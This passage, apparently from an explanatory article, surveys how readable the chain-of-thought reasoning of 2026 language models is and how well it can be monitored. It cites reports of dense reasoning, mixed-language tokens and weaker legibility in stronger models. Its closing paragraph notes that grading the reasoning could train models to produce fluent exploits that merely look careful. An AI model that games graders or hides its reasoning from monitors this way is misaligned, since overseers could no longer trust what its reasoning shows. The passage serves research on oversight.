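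The explanations can also hold together in the same model. Shorthand may begin because it usefully shortens the text, then spread by drift to places where it doesn't. A clean experiment would train copies of one model with and without a length limit, then replace the odd passages with plain paraphrases, dots or nothing.

### Reasoning in the models of 2026

Developers' reports describe the reasoning of recent models as harder to read, but seldom as gibberish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model released in June, describes their reasoning text as somewhat denser and more full of jargon than that of earlier models. The card also reports, in a passage quoted in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, that a review of the training data found illegible reasoning in a few types of task that the model worked on for a long time.

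Anthropic's measures of illegible thinking also rose somewhat in Claude Sonnet 5, released the same month. *Claude Sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* includes an extract that describes the text as generally dense or repetitive, or containing an occasional word in the wrong language. Apollo Research found the same kind of mixing in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, where 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the reasoning was stuck in repetitive loops. The substitutions that made sense look like drift, since a word with the same meaning in another language works equally well, while the loops look more like a breakdown.

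Reasoning can also become less useful to a reader even when it contains no strange words. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared how much chains of thought from a range of models helped weaker models, and found that those from the highest-performing models helped least. Stronger models may skip steps that they can do without but weaker models need. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures separately whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer.

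It is hard to tell how these models would write if their reasoning had never been graded. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI mistakenly let graders see the reasoning in some of its recent training runs. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three Claude models. A grader that sees the reasoning may reward clear prose, or prose that merely looks careful, and training could then produce the same fluent exploits in the reasoning as in an answer.
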